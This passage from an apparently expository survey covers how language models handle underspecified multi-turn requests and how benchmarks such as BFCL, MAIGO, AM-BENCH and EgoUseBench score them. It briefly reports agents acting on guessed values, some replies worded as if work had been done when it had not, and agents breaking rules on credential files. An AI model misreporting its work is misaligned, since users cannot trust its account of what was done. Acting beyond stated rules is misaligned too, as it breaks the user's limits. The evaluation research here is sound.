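Laban and colleagues propose four causes for the drop. First, models answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. A model that immediately answers "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" has to make up how many snowballs Jay needs and how quickly he makes them. Second, models rely too much on their earlier answers, adding to them when they should start again, which makes the answers longer and more cluttered. Third, they give most weight to the first and last messages and neglect the ones in between. Fourth, they write long replies, which introduce more assumptions and draw attention away from what the user said.

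The causes overlap, since a model can rely on its early answer in later turns, and a long reply has room for more guesses. Laban and colleagues call them potential causes, and patterns in transcripts can't show whether they are actual ones. A difficult problem might lead a model to write a longer answer and also to get it wrong, without the length causing the mistake. Testing a cause requires an experiment that changes one part of the conversation and keeps the rest the same.

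A simpler explanation is that later questions are harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses threads from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients' questions. Five models answered 948 questions from 238 threads in order, and an LLM judge compared each reply with the physician's. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

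Munnangi and Savage then replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' answers. This should have helped if a model's own mistakes were causing the drop, but on the second follow-up GPT-5's score fell further, to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse, the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash was too small to be conclusive, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions were simply harder. That may be right, but the replacement also made the earlier replies much shorter. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words, and the models' averaged between 227 and 386.

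Medical threads like these are largely episodic, because each follow-up has its own reference answer. There is no complete version of the question to compare with, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the questions, and a score that falls from turn to turn is weak evidence that a model is getting lost. Sharded tests avoid this problem because the FULL and SHARDED versions of a task contain the same request.

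### Replacing the model's earlier replies

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tests whether a model's own earlier replies hurt its performance. The researchers took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and left the user's messages unchanged. They then had the same model write the final reply again. If earlier replies mislead a model, removing their content should raise its score.

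Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain was small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Scores on software commands rose by 0.223, with all five models improving, but scores on Python functions fell by 0.133, with four of the five models getting worse. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average over all the tasks. The results may differ between tasks because a draft of a function is useful to build on, while a command written with guessed settings mostly has to be undone, but the experiment doesn't test this.

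The edit also makes the history much shorter, which might help by itself. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On the 264 conversations where they compared both versions, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The shorter history therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although matching word counts doesn't match the number of tokens the model reads.

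Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, but deleted the earlier replies completely.

| Task | Earlier replies kept | Earlier replies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Software commands | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Arithmetic | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% |

In both studies, earlier replies do the most harm on software commands. The results differ on Python functions, where deleting the replies seems to have helped Qwen2.5-7B a little. That gain could be chance, because Zheng and colleagues had only 164 programming problems and don't report a clear statistical result for them. Alternatively, small models may benefit less from their own drafts than large models do.

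### Editing one reply at a time

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* also looked for the individual replies that made the model do worse. The experiment used 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than on the FULL instruction. Each edit replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", after which the model rewrote all its later replies and the result was scored. The original conversation was restored before the next reply was edited, for a total of 1,440 edits with a valid score.

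In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these edits raised the score. Among the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, at least one edit turned a failure into a success in 48.4% of conversations. Averaged over the conversations, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made things worse. Whether an edit helped barely depended on how close the edited reply was to the end of the conversation, so deleting only the most recent replies or only the oldest ones wouldn't be a reliable fix.

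The 63.7% figure overstates how often a single reply was to blame. Models don't always write the same text twice, even at the least random setting, so running a failed conversation again will sometimes succeed without any edit. The researchers also chose conversations that had gone badly, and on a right-or-wrong task a failed conversation can't get any worse. On top of that, each conversation had about six edits and needed only one to succeed. If every rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the edit, the chance of at least one success in six would be

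$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

To measure how much of the improvement came from editing replies, the researchers tested 219 edits in 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations. For each edit, they also kept the original reply and had the model rewrite everything after it. The edited versions scored an average of 0.085 higher than these unedited reruns. The average gain over the original scores was larger, at 0.148, but that figure comes from the full set of 237 conversations. Of the 219 edits, 57 scored higher than the unedited rerun, 127 scored the same and 35 scored lower.

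The effect is real for this model, but without a matching set of reruns for the other conversations, it's impossible to tell what share of the 63.7% is due to the edits. The researchers also repeated the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations, and the direction of the effect was the same in all three runs in only 71.7% of them.

Replacing all the earlier replies at once in the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations raised the average score by 0.358 over an unedited rerun. The gain in the larger experiment was only 0.027 because it included successful conversations, which the replacement could make worse, whereas the 40 had all gone badly. Among all the conversations scored as right or wrong, replacing the replies fixed 303 of 595 failures but spoiled 195 of 1,329 successes.

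In all these experiments the user's messages stay fixed. A real user might have responded differently to a different reply, so the results show how the history affects the model but not how a whole conversation would have gone.

### Restating the request

If scattered details are the problem, repeating them in one place should help. Laban and colleagues tested this on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, restating the details either once at the end (RECAP) or at every turn (SNOWBALL).

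| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP recovered about half of the loss (44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o), and SNOWBALL recovered less (31% and 18%). RECAP requires knowing which message will be the last, and a real system usually lacks that information. It also gives the model one more attempt, which can only raise the score under the any-correct rule. SNOWBALL is more practical, but neither method brought the models close to their FULL scores, probably because their own earlier answers were still in the conversation.

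Tack and colleagues tested restatement on GPT 5.5 with database queries. At every turn, the model received a correct statement of what the user currently wanted, without the details the user had since changed. This raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in conversations where the user switched tasks, compared with 80% for the complete request. Reminding the model to reread the conversation before answering also helped, but less. A deployed system would have to write the restatements itself, and the tracking test with GPT 5.1 suggests that it would get some of them wrong after a switch.

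Restatement worked much better in some of Handa and Azad's search systems. In tests with three models where the search query was only the latest message, a closing recap of the clues recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for the three search methods that first have a language model extract names or keywords. With the other four, it recovered 7% to 39%, because a list of vaguely worded clues is still a poor query for methods that search with the text itself. Repeating the earlier clues at every turn gave a similar split, and with keyword search it lowered scores below those without repetition. The recap can recover more than 100% of the loss partly because it adds an attempt.

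Laban and colleagues suggest that when a conversation isn't working, users ask the model to put together everything it has been told and take that summary to a new conversation. This advice follows from the same results, since it amounts to giving the model a CONCAT instruction without its earlier answers, and CONCAT scores were close to FULL. They didn't test it with real users, and a confused model could include its own assumptions in the summary as if they were the user's requirements.

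### Lowering the temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Since so much of the loss shows up as unreliability, Laban and colleagues tested whether a lower temperature would help. With FULL instructions, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED conversations, the same change cut it only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini didn't improve, going from 49.8 to 51.0. When the simulated user's temperature was also set to 0, both models still had an unreliability of about 30.

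Laban and colleagues explain that a single different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it, and that models aren't fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. A low temperature also makes a model more likely to make the same wrong assumption each time, and can't correct it.

### Training on cleaned histories

*MAIGO* is a training method from May 2026 that tries to stop a model from writing replies that will mislead it later. At each turn $t$ of a SHARDED conversation, the model being trained sees the user's messages $u$ and its own replies $a$:

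$$C_t = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t).$$

Zheng and colleagues compare it with a reference copy of the same model, which they update slowly during training. The reference copy sees only the user's side of the conversation:

$$C_t^{\text{clean}} = (u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_t).$$

The model writes a reply from $C_t$, and training moves the probability it gives each word towards the probability the reference copy gives that word from $C_t^{\text{clean}}$. This teaches the model to reply as if its earlier answers weren't there. For the final reply, the reference copy is also given the complete instruction. Some of the training uses FULL instructions so that the model doesn't get worse at those. The method doesn't require a program that checks whether answers are right.

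On four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, *MAIGO*'s training method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average SHARDED accuracy from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its FULL accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.6%. The largest gain was on software commands, from 17.8% to 46.8%, where deleting the earlier replies had also helped the most. With the same number of training steps, ordinary training on examples reached an average of 53.0%, training with rewards for correct answers reached 55.2%, and RLSTA, which uses the model's behaviour on the complete instruction as a guide, reached 57.6%. Llama 3.1 8B improved by a similar amount with *MAIGO*, from 50.7% to 66.1%.

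When Zheng and colleagues left out the training on middle replies and kept the rest, SHARDED accuracy still reached 61.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from teaching the model to answer well at the end. Both parts of the training addressed a weakness in the model, the first by teaching it to avoid misleading replies and the second by teaching it to recover from them.

Zheng and colleagues trained and tested on the same four kinds of task, mostly with a separate set of trained adjustments for each. A single set trained on all four reached 68.3%, so the gain doesn't depend on specialising, although that run used more training data. They tested models with up to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even after training, Qwen2.5-7B was only 84% as accurate in SHARDED conversations as in FULL ones.

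## Correct answers that did not use the clarification

Systems usually score lower when details arrive in later turns, but a system can also score well without using those details. In the sales example, an assistant that always assumes the fiscal year will be right whenever the user means the fiscal quarter. It will be wrong for a user who means the calendar quarter, but the test will only show this if it includes such a user.

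### Ways to be right without the history

Suppose the sales conversation has three turns. In turn 1 the user asks for first-quarter sales, and the assistant asks "Calendar or fiscal?" In turn 2 the user writes "fiscal" and the assistant replies "Understood." In turn 3 the user writes "Give me the figure on one line for a slide", and the evaluator compares the reply with 55,000.

A carelessly worded final message can reveal which figure the user wants. If the user asks in turn 3 for "the fiscal figure on one line", the assistant doesn't need the first two turns. The clarification is also unnecessary if the assistant finds only fiscal figures in the records.

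A model can also reach the right answer by default. Many companies report by fiscal quarter, so a model may use the fiscal figure unless told otherwise. A model with no default can guess, and with $k$ equally likely readings it will be right $1/k$ of the time, which is half the time here.

More generally, suppose that reading $i$ is the intended one in a share $p_i$ of the test conversations, and that a system which ignores the clarification picks it with probability $g_i$. The system's expected score is

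$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\, g_i.$$

If the evaluators spread the intended readings evenly, every $p_i$ is $1/k$ and the score is $1/k$ whichever reading the system defaults to. If they usually choose the most common reading, a system that always assumes that reading scores much higher. For example, a system that always answers "fiscal" scores 80% on a test where 80% of the users mean fiscal.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, measured how often agents reach the intended reading without help. In 51 tasks where an agent must predict one column of a table, they renamed the correct column val_1 or val_2, gave the other name to a decoy column with the same distribution of values, and told the agent only to "predict value". Five agents predicted the intended column in 26% to 55% of runs and an alternative in 39% to 63%. The remaining runs failed or ran out of time.

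The correct column was val_1 in 31 of the 51 tasks, so always choosing val_1 would have been right 61% of the time and always choosing val_2 39% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 27% of the time, which is worse than either. That may be partly because agents sometimes invented their own target, as one did in a task about bike rentals.

Stoisser and colleagues also removed the evaluation metric from 61 other tasks, so that the prompt mentioned only a standard evaluation procedure. The agents built a real model suited to the original metric in 38% to 75% of runs. That is often better than a blind choice, presumably because many kinds of task have a customary metric. These tasks came from a different benchmark, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show that metrics are easier to guess than columns.

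In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) left out different kinds of information and never answered the agents' questions. They ran five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and context, on 48 tasks. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when they had all the information. They succeeded in 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing, and in 27.8% when the context was ambiguous and 19.4% when it was missing.

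Those four figures show roughly what agents can achieve without the missing information. They understate how often a guess is right, because an agent that stopped to ask a question usually left the task unfinished. Even so, a test in which the user supplies the information later should compare its scores with figures like these, since a system that ignores that information would still score above zero.

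### Changing the conversation and running it again

To test whether a system used the clarification, an evaluator can change part of the conversation, run the system again several times, and score the answers to each version against that version's correct answer. The table shows how this would work for the sales conversation.

| What the evaluator changes | System that uses "fiscal" | System that defaults to fiscal |
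|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Keeps only the last user message | Asks which figure | Asks which figure |
| Shuffles the earlier messages | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Removes only the clarification | Asks again, or gives both figures | 55,000 |
| Swaps "fiscal" for "calendar" | 40,000 | 55,000 |

Keeping only the last message shows whether that message gives away the answer. If a system that is given only "Give me the fiscal figure on one line" can answer correctly, the conversation doesn't test the use of history. In the version above, neither system can answer, because the message doesn't mention sales. So the answer depends on something earlier in the conversation, but this test can't show whether that is the clarification or just the original request.

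Shuffling the messages tests whether a system uses their order, which matters when a user changes New York to Brooklyn. The test is useless for the sales conversation, because "fiscal" means the same wherever it appears. It is also useless for sharded instructions, because a model that does equally well when the shards are shuffled is behaving correctly.

To see how the model answers by default, the evaluator has to remove the clarification and any trace of it in the assistant's replies. If the assistant had replied "Understood, the fiscal year", deleting only the user's message would leave the answer in the history. Deleting the message also leaves the assistant's question unanswered, which can make the conversation read oddly, so it may be better to replace the user's "fiscal" with a message such as "Let me check".

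The swap changes which answer is right and keeps everything else the same. The system passes only if it answers 55,000 in the original and 40,000 in the swapped version. The paired requests on the Berkeley leaderboard, one with a value and one without, work differently because they change whether the model should act.

### What the swap can rule out

Suppose a system ignores the clarification and answers "fiscal" with probability $q$. It gets the fiscal version right with probability $q$ and the calendar version right with probability $1-q$. If the two runs are independent, the probability that it gets both right is

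$$q(1-q) \leq \tfrac{1}{4},$$

and the maximum occurs when $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A system with a strong default does worse. If $q$ is 0.9, it passes the original version 90% of the time but both versions only 9% of the time, and if it always answers "fiscal" it never passes both. Five different pairs are enough to make an accidental clean sweep very unlikely, since the probability is at most $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand.

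Most systems probably fall between always using the clarification and never using it. Suppose a system uses it with probability $u$ and otherwise falls back on its default. Its accuracy on the fiscal and calendar versions is then

$$A_F = u + (1-u)q, \qquad A_C = u + (1-u)(1-q).$$

Adding the two gives $A_F + A_C = 1 + u$, so

$$u = A_F + A_C - 1.$$

A system that scores 95% on the fiscal version and 55% on the calendar version uses the clarification half the time. The other half of the time, it ignores the clarification and answers "fiscal" nine times out of ten. If the test contained only the fiscal version, the system would score 95% and the problem would not show.

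This estimate assumes that the system always gives one of the two figures and makes no other mistakes. A system that always used the clarification but got the figure wrong one time in ten would score 90% on each version, and the formula would give an estimate of 80% instead of 100%. The estimate is therefore more reliable on easy tasks, or when the system is also tested on a version in which the user gives the complete request in one message.

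Some clarifications are harder to swap than others. Both versions of the conversation need a correct answer, the two answers must differ, and the other turns must fit both versions. If the user mentions in turn 3 that the year starts in July, changing the clarification to "calendar" would contradict that message. Sharded arithmetic problems are easy to change. If three snowballs melt every 15 minutes instead of two, Jay gains eight an hour and needs seven and a half hours instead of five. Lucky guesses are rare in such problems, but the swap can reveal that a model memorized the published answer.

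*Lost with a Map* (2026) varies this design. In its artificial dialogues about finding a restaurant or hotel, the user first asks for one value, such as a price range, and then for another. The last message tells the system either to apply the change or to ignore it and keep the first value. The two versions are identical up to that message, so the first value is in the same place whether or not it is still valid. Neither last message names a value, so a system needs both the instruction and the history to answer.

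### Early evidence that models ignored the history

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019), Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues trained small neural networks on four collections of dialogues and altered the history only during testing. Their ten alterations included shuffling the messages, keeping only the last one, and scrambling the words inside every message. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A rise in perplexity means the alteration made the real reply harder to predict.

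On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) had a perplexity of 28.73 when the conversations were unaltered. Scrambling the words in every message raised it by only 0.15, and removing all but the last message raised it by 3.28. Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models were far from using all the information available to them.

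The size of the effect depended heavily on the dialogues. In MutualFriends, where two speakers compare lists to find out which friend they share, keeping only the last message raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.63 to about 31. In small talk, many replies suit almost any history, so a model can predict them about as well without it. A lack of sensitivity to history can therefore reflect the dataset as much as the model.

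*On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) made the no-history system a standard point of comparison. On QuAC, a model that saw only the passage and the current question scored 60.4 for word overlap with human answers. A larger version with extra training scored 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of GraphFlow, which uses the history. However, the 65.6 and 64.9 scores come from different sets of questions.

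The researchers recommend reporting each system's gain over a no-history system built on the same language model. One method for marking earlier answers in the passage scored 69.8, which was 9.4 points above the no-history model. On conversations that included other systems' wrong answers, its score fell to 60.1. But the no-history model's score fell to 49.9 on the same questions, so the gain grew slightly, to 10.2 points. Judged by raw scores alone, the method would seem to have become much worse at using the history.

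*CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use conversation history, with 1,080 pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's last message. In one pair, the user has mentioned that her sister is a baker in France. The easy version asks about working in a country "other than France", and the hard version asks only about "a different country". The model also gets a passage about bakeries in France and Germany, and a good reply suggests Germany.

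Ghaddar and colleagues trained two models on FaithDial, a benchmark that rewards replies for sticking to a supplied passage. Human annotators judged 23% of one model's replies correct on the easy version and 10% on the hard one. The other model scored 21% and 13%. Much of the failure was unrelated to the earlier messages, since the models often copied the passage even when the last message was complete. The drop from easy to hard is the part caused by having to use the earlier messages.

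The benchmark's automatic measures barely showed that drop. The first model's word overlap with the correct reply was 22.8 on the easy version and 22.0 on the hard one. FaithDial's detector for invented claims flagged 16.0% of the correct replies written by people, but only 0.6% of the second model's replies on the hard version. The detector compares a reply with the passage without using the conversation, so it can flag a reply that uses something the user said earlier. Because the model and the detector both ignored the history, each one's error was harder to notice.

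Larger models that hadn't been trained on FaithDial did much better. Given three examples, Mixtral got 71% of the easy conversations and 64% of the hard ones right, and ChatGPT got 66% and 56%. Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training on FaithDial had led the smaller models to neglect the conversation.

### How much real conversations depend on earlier turns

Current models use the history, but many real messages don't require it. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) took 180 conversations from a commercial collection and PRISM, a public dataset. GPT-5.4-mini answered the last message of each conversation once with the full history and once with none. An LLM judge found that in 44.7% of cases the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do. The answer with full history was better in 36.2% of cases and worse in 6.0%, so in more than half of the conversations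 the model answered equally well from the last message alone. These percentages are weighted to match the collections.

The true effect of the history may be smaller than 44.7%. The model answered only once in each condition, so we don't know how often two answers with the same full history would also have differed. When the model received a short summary instead of the earlier messages, its answers were almost as satisfactory (3.78 out of 4, compared with 3.80), yet 30.8% differed materially from those with the full history. Some of these differences probably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

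Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using two other collections of real conversations. A language model classified 36.4% of the user messages after the first as self-contained. Four models often answered about as well when they saw only the latest exchange and the new message as when they saw the full conversation, but did substantially worse with no history.

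A benchmark built from chat logs will contain many conversations that can't show whether a system uses earlier turns. Evaluators can screen for these by running each last message on its own and setting aside the ones a model answers correctly. One run isn't enough, because the model may have guessed. Checking the wording for signs of dependence isn't a safe substitute for this test. Tannenbaum used a simple program to sort conversations by such signs, including words that refer back to something earlier, and the answers still differed materially in 31.0% of the conversations it rated least dependent.

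The effect of removing the whole history is also hard to interpret. If the score stays the same, the model may have ignored the history, or some parts may have helped while others hurt. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting only the assistant's earlier replies raised the accuracy of all six video models tested, by between 2.4 and 12.1 points. The models were clearly using those replies, and this made their answers less accurate.

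*When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested multimodal models. For one type of question, restating the user's earlier question corrected 12.7% to 35.3% of the cases tested and introduced errors in at most 1.0%, but neutralising the model's outdated answer made two of the three models less accurate. A test that removes all earlier turns at once mixes these effects, whereas removing or swapping only the clarification keeps the original request and the assistant's replies in place.

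### Reviewing the runs that passed

Evaluators can also read the successful runs and check what the system knew when it acted. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *EgoUseBench* for agents that help someone wearing a camera, such as smart glasses. The agent sees video of the wearer's surroundings and carries out requests on simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to several things in view. The agent can ask questions, and the first always gets a fixed reply that identifies which thing the wearer means.

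Scoring uses only the final state of the website. Each of four models attempted all 28 tasks once, and 78 of the 112 runs passed. Chen and colleagues then read each successful run up to the point where the agent selected the item it kept. The table shows what they found.

| When the agent chose the item | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| A reply to its question had settled the ambiguity | 3 |
| The available evidence had settled it, or one item suited every reading | 3 |
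| At least two readings still required different items | 69 |
| The record was unclear | 3 |

In 88% of the successes, the agent chose before it was clear what the wearer meant. Only three of the 112 runs included a question, and all three passed. If a pass also required the ambiguity to be settled before the choice, the pass rate would fall from 70% to about 5%, or 8% if the unclear cases were included.

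The agents weren't guessing at random, however. At least two thirds of the runs excluding those in the other three rows passed, whereas choosing evenly between two objects would give only half. The agents' defaults may often have matched the object the task writers had in mind, or the video may have contained hints too weak for the reviewers to count. The sample is small, and the four models attempted the same 28 tasks, so a few tasks with an obvious default could have produced many of the successes.

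Chen and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts when they built the tasks. They looked for any outcome that would be acceptable under every plausible reading, because an agent could reach it without seeing the missing information. Their definition of a shortcut explicitly excludes lucky guesses. The check therefore detects tasks that an agent can always solve without the missing information, but allows tasks where a default is usually right.

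To detect correct answers that did not use the clarification, each task would need a second version in which the reply to the agent's question names the other object. An agent that never asks would see the same information in both versions, so it couldn't pass both more than a quarter of the time.

### When a correct default should count

A user who asks a colleague for first-quarter sales often expects the fiscal figure without a follow-up question, especially in a company whose reports all use the fiscal year. An assistant that asked about every possible second meaning would be tiresome. Failing an assistant for making the same assumption as a sensible colleague would penalise good judgment, so relying on a default isn't enough reason to reject an answer.

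Whether a default is reasonable depends on what the assistant knew when it answered. If the company's reports all use the fiscal year, choosing "fiscal" is an inference from evidence, but if nothing favours either reading, a correct answer is luck. The intended reading in a test may be arbitrary. Stoisser and colleagues describe theirs as a scoring convention and say that an agent isn't supposed to work it out from an ambiguous prompt. Their two columns were designed to be equally plausible, so an agent that chose the right one shouldn't get credit for understanding the task.

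Whether the assistant states its assumption also matters. "First-quarter sales were 55,000, using the fiscal year" lets a user who meant the calendar quarter notice the mistake. In the column tasks, Stoisser and colleagues found that at most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that let the user override it, even when the agent had acknowledged the ambiguity in its working notes. An unstated assumption is more acceptable when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, as with a figure in a chat, than when an agent sends a payment.

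These considerations apply only until the user clarifies. Once the user writes "fiscal", the assistant no longer needs a default. If it ignores the message and answers correctly anyway, its default happened to match what the user wanted. The user still gets the right figure, so it is fair to count the task as completed. But an evaluator can't tell from this result whether the assistant would have followed "calendar", and needs the swap to find out.

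A similar problem arises with failures. In *AM-BENCH*, when the agents weren't told about a restriction, they completed 77.5% of the tasks and succeeded in none, because every completed run broke a rule that the checker still enforced. An agent can't follow an arbitrary rule that nobody has mentioned, so most of those failures don't show that it neglected anything. But some rules forbade opening files that held credentials, and a careful person might have avoided those files without being told.

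Evaluators can reduce the influence of defaults by hiding details that have many possible values. In *MultiVerse*, a 2026 tool-use benchmark from Google DeepMind that shares its name with the image benchmark mentioned earlier, one user asks an agent to rearrange a family dinner, but her preferred time isn't recorded in any of the services the agent can search. The agent is much less likely to guess that time correctly than to guess which of two quarters a user means. Even so, 29.5% of attempts at tasks with missing information ended without the agent consulting the user.

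The simulated user in that benchmark may also correct a wrong value, but only if the agent states it while the action can still be changed. An agent that proposes seven o'clock before sending the email can therefore learn the right time without asking directly.

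## Scoring the decision to ask

Swapping the clarification shows whether a system used what the user told it, but not whether the system should have asked. To grade that decision, an evaluator has to score the turn where the information was missing. Some benchmarks contain such turns but don't score them.

### A leaderboard that skips the turn

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has 800 multi-turn items in four categories of 200. Two of the categories give the model everything it needs. In the other two, one turn lacks either a value the user left out or a function the designers removed from the model's list of tools. Under the official task definition, the model should then ask for what is missing, or reply in words, without calling a tool.

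Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the checker does not score the turn with missing information. Each item has a reference list of calls for every turn. When the list for a turn contains a call, the model fails the item if it makes none. If it does make a call, the checker compares the simulated environment with the reference version. The list is empty for the turn with missing information, so the checker skips that turn. A guessed call still runs and can cause a later failure by leaving the environment in the wrong state, but asking a question has no effect on the score.

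The scripted user supplies the missing detail on the turn after the model's first question. If the model then asks for confirmation before acting, its reply contains no call and the item fails.

In one item, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and the script names Apple a turn later. GPT-5.4 asked which stock, placed the order and passed. When a prompt told it to act without asking, it tried to buy a stock with the symbol PROM. The simulated exchange rejected the order, and the model still passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple correctly and bought the shares immediately, but it failed because it placed no order on the next turn, when the checker expected one.

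The maintainers added a check of this turn on 31 October 2024 and removed it on 8 November, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performed correctly once it had the missing information. That is worth measuring, but it is a different ability, and nothing has replaced the check.

### Scoring matched pairs

The leaderboard's designers made each incomplete item by removing one thing from a complete one, so it already contains what an evaluator needs to score the decision to ask. Liu and Han looked at whether the model tried to change anything on that turn, for example by placing an order or writing a file. Checking a price or a balance doesn't count as acting, but a rejected order does, because the model had decided to place it.

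From 400 incomplete items, Liu and Han kept 365 that matched their complete versions and had no known errors. They then removed 134 because the missing information affected only a lookup or a login, so there was no action to hold back from. They removed eight more after checking the items by hand, mostly because the conversation already gave the missing value or the call didn't need it. That left 223 pairs of incomplete and complete items.

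If $a$ is the share of complete turns on which the model acts, and $h$ the share of incomplete turns on which it holds back, then

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + h).$$

GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for an average of $(83.4 + 78.0)/2 = 80.7$. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50. The table compares this measure with the official score on the same incomplete items.

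| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

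GPT-5.4 came first on the decision to ask but sixth of seven on the official score. Qwen3.6-27B had the best official score but came fifth on the decision. The two rankings clearly differ, but GPT-5.4's lead on that decision is less certain. It came first in 77.8% of random resamples of the pairs. In 27 pairs, the incomplete request also included something the model could properly do immediately, such as setting a parking brake when the tool for locking the doors was missing. Without those pairs, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Max tie at 82.1.

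An LLM judge found that when the model held back, 86.5% of its replies asked for the missing information or reported that the function was unavailable. About 5% were worded as if the model had done the work or knew the value. The formula treats all these replies alike, so it measures restraint better than communication.

This scoring can also penalise sensible caution. GPT-5.4 failed to act on 37 complete turns. On 21 of them it made no call and wrote what it was waiting for, such as login details or approval for a purchase. On some turns it declined to use a password that the user had pasted into the chat. Liu and Han count all 37 as mistakes because the user had already given all the necessary information. A real user might have welcomed being asked before a large purchase.

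### Two prompts that changed the score

Liu and Han then gave two models a short added instruction each. They told GPT-5.4 to act as soon as it had enough information, without asking questions or refusing, and Gemma 4 31B to ask before changing anything if a detail was missing or unclear. The first three rows of the table show percentages before and after the instruction was added, and the last three show the change in the official score in points.

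| | GPT-5.4, told to act | Gemma 4 31B, told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when complete | 83.4 → 97.8 | 97.8 → 95.1 |
| Holds back when incomplete | 78.0 → 65.9 | 59.2 → 70.9 |
| Decision accuracy | 80.7 → 81.8 | 78.5 → 83.0 |
| Official score, missing value | +13.5 | +0.5 |
| Official score, missing function | +16.0 | −5.0 |
| Official score, complete items | +23.5 | −6.5 |

GPT-5.4 became more willing to act both when it had the information it needed and when it didn't, and the effects on its decision accuracy nearly cancelled out. Its decision accuracy rose by 1.1 points (95% interval −2.5 to 4.8), while its official score rose sharply. Gemma's decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of the four categories, although the fall for missing functions could be due to chance.

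Part of the gain in the official score reflects a real improvement that the leaderboard is right to reward, because the instruction helped GPT-5.4 finish tasks. Liu and Han examined the 83 items that the model failed without the instruction and passed with it. In about 55% of them, the uninstructed model had asked its question, received the information, and then stopped making calls on a later turn. But the instruction also doubled the share of turns with a missing value on which GPT-5.4 tried to act anyway, from 11.4% to 22.8%, and the official score imposed no direct penalty for that. A developer who tuned a model to this leaderboard would have no reason to keep it from acting when a value is missing.

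### Asking and then answering

A system that asks at the right time still has to use the reply. The chance of handling an ambiguous turn well is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{asks and answers correctly}) = P(\text{asks}) \times P(\text{answers correctly} \mid \text{asks}).$$

For the two models that Su and Healey trained, the rates given earlier multiply to the overall accuracy they report, $0.68 \times 0.28 = 0.19$ for the Llama model and $0.71 \times 0.18 = 0.13$ for the Qwen model. Overall accuracy can't be larger than accuracy after the right decision (0.19 against 0.28 for the Llama model), but Su and Healey mistakenly write in one sentence that it can't be smaller.

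The product also suggests that the Llama model would gain more from answering better after it asks than from asking more often. It would reach 28% if it always asked on ambiguous turns but answered no better afterwards, and 68% if it asked as often as it does now and always answered correctly afterwards. These figures are rough, because the turns where the model fails to ask may be harder than the rest. Extra synthetic training conversations brought only modest gains, and adding written-out reasoning to the training data sometimes made results worse.

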